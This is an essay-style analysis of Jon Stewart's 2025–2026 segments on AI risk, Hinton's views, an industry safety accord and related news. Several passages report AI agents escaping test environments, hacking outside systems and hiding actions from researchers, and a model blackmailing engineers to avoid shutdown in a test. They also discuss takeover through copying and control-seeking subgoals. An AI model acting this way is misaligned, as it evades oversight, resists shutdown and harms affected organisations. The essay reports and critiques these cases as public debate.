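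This answer is fair if one person guards the plug, but less convincing if several people who never talk to the AI can each shut it down, a case Stewart didn't ask about. Hinton had made a stronger point a minute earlier, while explaining why digital minds are immortal. Anyone who has saved a network's connection strengths can restore the same system on new machines after the original hardware is destroyed. If an AI could copy itself to computers elsewhere, unplugging one machine would not stop it.

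In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ma (2026) reports Hinton's view of the episode in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The agents had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and they also worked out how to cooperate and how to hide what they had done from the researchers. The episode is evidence that containment can fail even when no AI persuades a person to let it out.

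### The question that got lost

When Stewart brought up sentient AI, Hinton asked, "So why do you associate turning on humans with sentient?" Stewart answered that sentience must include some ego, and ego includes thinking that you know better. He imagined AI on a bar stool in the place where he grew up, saying "these idiots don't know what they're doing".

Hinton said that most people don't know what they mean by "sentient", and the conversation turned to consciousness instead of why an AI might seek control without any ego. He believes most of us wrongly picture the mind as an inner theatre. In his view, if he took LSD and reported little pink elephants, he would be saying that his perception was misfiring, and that it would be working properly if there really were pink elephants in front of him. He would not be describing objects in an inner theatre.

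He then applied this to a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to the wrong place. Once told about the prism, it says the object is straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of seeing it to one side. Hinton said the chatbot would be using the phrase exactly as we do, and he called the idea of a line between us and machines here "rubbish".

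Hinton himself says, though, that chatbots learn what to say about themselves from what people say. He used this to explain why they deny having experiences, but it applies equally to a chatbot that claims to have one. The prism story therefore shows little more than that the machine can use the phrase correctly. Hinton would reply that there is nothing more to show, because "there is no such thing as an experience" beyond such reports. That will satisfy only people who already accept his theory of the mind. He has been reluctant to draw moral conclusions from the theory. 凤凰网 reports that in October 2026 he said that talk of duties to these "alien beings" loses an audience, and that he would be selfish and side with humans.

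None of this explains why an AI would want control or how likely a takeover is. When Stewart called the technology "the thing that's going to kill us all in 10 years", Hinton said "not necessarily kill us all, but maybe". He also said that AI taking over "might destroy humanity", and that most experts expect AI much smarter than people within twenty years.

Hinton gave the missing reason in an *Atlantic* interview of September 2026, which Ma describes. He imagined an AI with the job of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But even that AI would find it useful to have subgoals, which are steps that help with the main goal. It can't finish a task if someone switches it off, and most tasks are easier with more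 control. It might therefore take control away from us "because that's the way to get stuff done". It could do this without being conscious or thinking we are idiots.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of this view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved one, and that nobody has to build one into a machine. This is a good answer to Stewart's AI on the bar stool, but it works less well against Hinton's argument, because the subgoals he describes come from the task and need no instinct. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton also points to models that have tried to blackmail engineers to avoid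 being shut down. The well-known case took place in a fictional scenario Anthropic set up as a test, but nobody had told the model to protect itself.

Hinton has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, on whether the motive is possible.

It is less clear that the motive would be strong enough to matter, or that people would fail to notice and stop it. In his carbon dioxide example, Hinton accepts that a very intelligent AI would know what we meant, but he worries that it wouldn't necessarily care. He says the main concern of these systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He has proposed giving them something like a "maternal instinct" towards people, according to Fortune.

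Hinton told CBS in 2025 that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" (quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*), and called the figure a "wild guess". Later reports often give the same range as his estimate of human extinction, but an AI could take control and leave people alive. He discussed extinction on the BBC in September 2026, saying that 10% did not seem unreasonable but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, as 凤凰网 reports. He also thought the danger might now be ten years away or less, where he had once thought 30 to 50.

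Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that month that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. Hinton said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, but he is right that the number isn't based on a calculation. Hinton had told Stewart plainly that he makes predictions from "gut feelings". The bus comparison also assumes the 10% that is in dispute, but not knowing the odds is no reason to treat them as zero.

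### "After Skynet"

After Hinton left, Stewart discussed the interview with his producers. Gillian Spear said it looked as if the technology companies would end up both explaining AI and choosing how to regulate it. "And profit off of it," Stewart added. The Singju Post (2025) attributes Spear's remark to Stewart and several of the producers' other lines to Hinton, but the captions name the speakers.

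Spear wondered what it would take for countries to see that they had to coordinate. Stewart said that "if people behave as people have, it will be after Skynet", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. That would be too late in Hinton's view, since he told the *Guardian* a year later that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Stewart expected no better on global warming, and said people would get serious about it when the water was "about halfway up my rather prodigious nose".

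## The 2026 monologues and interviews on extinction and self-regulation

In his 2025 interview with Hinton, Stewart worried mostly about people misusing AI and found it hard to picture AI systems turning on humans. A year later, he raised both dangers with his television audience. He brought up AI in at least four monologues between 21 September and 30 November 2026. In those weeks he also interviewed a critic of Silicon Valley's politics and a researcher who had just left Anthropic.

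### Claude and Pedro

On 21 September Stewart played clips of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Fox News commentators dismissing worries that data centres use up resources, that AI will make workers redundant, and that AI systems have hacked other computers by themselves. Then he asked, "What if I told you the AI name wasn't Claude but Pedro?" The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* describes the next clips, in which the same people warned that immigrants were taking Americans' resources and jobs.

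The joke makes the same complaint about a different culprit. Someone who cared about lost jobs and strained resources would be alarmed whoever caused them. Stewart implies that if the commentators aren't alarmed when a company's product is the cause, they objected to Pedro more than to the harm.

They could answer that they object to people breaking immigration law, whereas a data centre has a permit. They could also say that the profits from AI stay in the country, but that is little comfort to someone who has lost a job to it, and neither answer addresses the hacking.

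A viewer who accepts the comparison can also resolve the inconsistency by worrying more about AI or less about immigrants. On jobs, there is good evidence for worrying less about immigrants. In *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences found that immigration has little long-run effect on the overall wages and employment of native-born workers. Unlike AI systems, immigrants also create work for other people by renting flats and buying groceries.

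Stewart finished with a theory about why Trump likes AI so much. Foutch (2026), in *Jon Stewart Pauses After He Mocks Trump's Relationship With His Kids*, calls Trump's stance aggressively pro-AI. Stewart's first reason was that the president had millions invested in the technology. His second was that "He's AI!", which he supported with a montage of Trump slurring his words and demanding a lot of water. The second reason was a joke, but Stewart returned to Trump's investments two weeks later.

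### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, not superintelligence in the usual sense, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

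Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
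2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the fixes happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, the accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

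Stewart took up the accord on 5 October. As he had in April 2024, he intercut AI executives promising an end to poverty, disease and drudgery with the executives stammering about what would happen to jobs or the human species. He then turned to Trump's reason for trusting them: "We have the smartest people in the world watching over each other." Stewart sarcastically agreed that high-IQ people would never have trouble keeping each other within moral and legal lines, citing the 2008 financial crisis as an example. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* quotes him asking, "Why can't we just fucking slow this down," instead of leaving regulation to people with a clear conflict of interest.

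The conflict is real because a company that delays a model for safety reasons bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also mentions a leaked investor prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

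Outside auditors and board committees amount to more than Trump's phrase "self-police" suggests, and rivals have some reason to expose each other's failures. But the terms Mascellino lists don't stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor, or penalize it for ignoring what the auditor finds. The 2008 comparison fits well here, because banks paid the rating agencies that gave top marks to bad mortgage securities. It is a weaker argument for regulation, because government bank supervisors also missed the danger.

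Stewart then suggested why Trump was so relaxed. "What, did they give you millions of dollars or something?" he asked, then reluctantly told the audience that apparently they had. Boyle (2026), in *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift*, adds that Musk gave $290 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and that Trump has bought and sold shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. A White House spokesperson told the BBC that the portfolio presents "no conflict of interest" because neither Trump nor his family can influence how it is invested.

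That is a decent answer to the charge that Trump picks shares using inside knowledge, but it does little to answer Stewart's charge. A president who knows he owns Nvidia shares can gain from a policy that suits Nvidia even if he didn't pick them. The money still doesn't show why Trump signed the accord, and China gives him another reason to leave the industry alone.

### "No killer robots"

Trump often argues that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Stewart played clips of Republicans making the same argument, ending with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who expected killer robots to come and said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." Stewart offered a third option, "No killer robots", and apologised in case someone had already suggested it.

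It's a good joke, but it doesn't answer Cruz's argument, which assumes that somebody will build the robots. If so, a country that stops alone only makes sure that the other side has them first. Both countries might prefer a world without such weapons and still build them for fear of being the only one without them. Stewart's option therefore needs both governments to stop and each to be able to check on the other, and he doesn't explain how to arrange that in either recap.

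The race argument also has a gap, because it works only for weapons that obey their owners, the danger Hinton called misuse. An American robot is better for Americans than a Chinese one only as long as Americans control it. If AI systems escape control, it won't matter much which country built them, and a race leaves less time to make them safe. The leading country can also slow down without stopping, by using part of its lead for testing.

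Companies would find this hard to do by themselves. One that pauses may lose its customers to the others, and if they all agree to pause together, they risk trouble under the antitrust law that Lina Khan described on Stewart's show. A government can make the same demand of every company at once. This seems to me a better argument against self-regulation than the greed of the people involved, because it would hold even if none of the six signatories were greedy.

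The monologue turned into a sketch when Jolly, the cuddly animated mascot of Meta's AI agent Muse, interrupted it. Jolly danced and spoke in a squeaky voice. It knew an embarrassing secret from Stewart's youth and asked for his power of attorney, to make life easier. When he refused, it switched to a gangster's voice and threatened to do things "the hard way", by getting into water systems and launching missiles. The moral was that people had handed over control of their lives to make writing emails a little easier.

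The first half of the sketch is more plausible than the second. People already give software agents access to their email and bank accounts to save time, without being threatened. An AI with that much access would also have less need to persuade anyone, the route to power that Hinton had stressed.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

The guest that night was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and later accused the company of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘More Sobering Than I Imagined’* (Austin, 2026) reports that he had also claimed that people in the field acknowledge a very real chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade.

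Coxon doesn't seem to be giving the warning for money, which makes it more credible but doesn't prove him right. Previty (2026) reports in *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* that he left four months into the job, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has a stake in OpenAI that would probably lose value if governments forced the industry to slow down.

Stewart asked Coxon when he had first seen the danger. Coxon pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he described as "a group that worked together of their own accord" on a hack that nobody had told them to carry out. According to Previty, OpenAI gave a broadly similar account, calling it the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. But the agents had been instructed to exploit a software flaw, so they did not come up with the idea of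 hacking themselves.

Coxon was at Anthropic by July, so he probably learned of the attack much as other outsiders did. He could have chosen examples from his own employer. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had by then disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

An argument from such break-ins to human extinction needs many more steps, and Stewart seems to have let Coxon skip most of them. The two debated the good and bad sides of the "utopia" that technology leaders promise. But Stewart does not ask, in either Austin's or Previty's account, how AI would kill people or what the risk estimates are based on. He said he was "dumbstruck" and that the conversation was "more sobering than I imagined it to be".

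He also wondered at how few people in the industry had spoken up, asking, "Ten of you? Fifteen?" That may be about right for people who have resigned and denounced their employers, but many more have warned of the danger. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Most of them then went back to work, and I suspect Stewart could have made a stronger point about that than about the shortage of whistleblowers.

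In its recap of the episode, The A.V. Club mentions a "purported" 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, without naming a source. The range may combine separate estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction. If the upper figure comes from Amodei, the range mixes two outcomes.

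Neither Austin nor Previty reports a reply to Coxon from Anthropic. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company defends its work in general as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This is Cruz's argument applied to companies instead of countries, and it has the same weakness, because every competitor can make it. Coxon and his former colleagues disagree about whether someone who believes in the risk should keep building AI, but Hubinger's estimate shows that they don't necessarily disagree about how large the risk is.

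### One router

On Friday 13 November, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded departing flights across the United States for over four hours. Microsoft's email service failed the same day, and by Monday customers of Chase and other banks were having trouble accessing their accounts. Stewart opened his Monday show with a story in which these failures and a riverboat accident had cost him the part of James Bond. Raw Story's *Jon Stewart's airport weekend from hell brings down the house* (2026) has the whole routine.

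The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, explained that a contractor replacing old copper lines with fibre had set off a fault in a router, which flooded other systems with data. Stewart could not believe that the country had a "Turn Off America" switch in Arkansas, and compared the system to Christmas lights that all go out when one bulb does. He was also suspicious because 70% of the copper had already been replaced without trouble. *‘Turn Off America Switch?!’* (Gilmour, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The suspicion is unfounded, since a system with a single weak point can survive a lot of maintenance before somebody hits that point.

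When a reporter asked whether AI might have caused the failure, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, corrected the term to "SI". Stewart imagined an official interrupting a warning of plane crashes to insist on "the Gulf of *America*". He later turned to technology leaders and replayed the clip of Peter Thiel hesitating over whether the human race should endure. Stewart accused the leaders of "leveraging existential danger on a future we don't even fucking need" and called on viewers to unplug "from the Matrix" and be human again. These lines come from The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart suggests unplugging American infrastructure and plugging it in again*.

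The A.V. Club's recap connects the outages to the rush to automate everything with AI, but none of the lines it quotes from Stewart blames AI for them. There was little basis for blaming AI for the grounded flights, because Duffy's explanation involved a contractor and a router, not AI.

The weekend supports the more modest claim that a person or an AI system might not need to be especially clever to ground a country's planes on purpose, if one router can do it by accident.

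Stewart's remedy doesn't follow from this. A viewer who gives up AI will still be stuck at the airport when the router fails, and will be no safer from a system that others build. Slowing the industry down, as he had proposed in October, at least addresses the danger he was describing. Whether we need the future on offer also depends on who "we" are. Someone with an incurable disease may be willing to accept more risk for a cure than a healthy person is.

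### Tech leaders and democracy

Two days later, Stewart's podcast guest was Gil Durán, who wrote *The Nerd Reich*, a book about big tech, Trump and fascism. Stewart asked of the technology elite, "This a purposeful threat to democracy, yes?" He then asked whether they had made specific anti-democratic moves or revealed their motives explicitly. His first question invited agreement, but he was right to follow it by asking for specifics, given the book's title.

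Christy (2026) thought the episode had gone badly wrong. *'Capitalism Has Declared War On Democracy'*, written for the conservative site NewsBusters, describes a "flood of Nazi and fascist accusations" as wild though not unexpected. Christy has a point about the vocabulary, because comparisons with Nazis are likely to put off the conservatives whose support any AI law would need, some of whom may well distrust large technology companies themselves.

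As for explicit motives, Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." But the essay recommends escaping from politics into cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea, and doesn't call for taking over a government. Thiel is also only one investor, and he did not sign the accord.

The accord itself is a better example of what Stewart was asking about, and it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. It leaves decisions that could affect everybody to six companies that voters can't remove. But an elected president chose that arrangement, and Congress can replace it.

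### Nvidia and "civilizational Jenga"

On 30 November Stewart discussed Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lost his job and regained it within days. Television pundits had said the company was too important to the American economy to do without him, and Vice President JD Vance had spoken of the "SI race with China". Stewart asked why society was bending its rules "for this one company".

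Stewart illustrated his answer on the desk with a globe and toy soldiers. In his model, freedom, democracy, Cyber Monday and the future of humanity all rested on AI, which rested on "six knuckleheads who want to turn your grandma into a data center". They depended on a single chip company, which depended on Huang and got its chips from Taiwan. "You expect us to just accept this precarious civilizational Jenga?" he asked. If it was all true, he said, we should be covering these people in bubble wrap and making them live underground. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart attempts to get to the bottom of the NVIDIA scandal* describes the props.

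Here Stewart took the industry's claims at face value. If civilisation depends on AI, letting it depend on one executive is reckless, and if it doesn't, Nvidia has no claim to special treatment. Nvidia's defenders could reply that they only mean a crisis at the company would hurt the stock market and delay American AI by some months. That is believable, but it's a much weaker reason for bending rules.

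The tower is also sturdier in places than Stewart suggested. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia has thousands of engineers besides Huang. Taiwan is the real weak point, because one manufacturer there, TSMC, makes most of these chips, including those of Nvidia's competitors. A war or blockade would disrupt the supply of nearly all of them at once.

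This has an advantage that Stewart didn't mention. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that chips are one of the easier parts of AI to regulate, partly because so few companies can make the advanced ones. The United States already relies on this when it restricts chip exports to China. If a government wanted to slow AI down, as Stewart had asked in October, it would have to deal with only a handful of suppliers.
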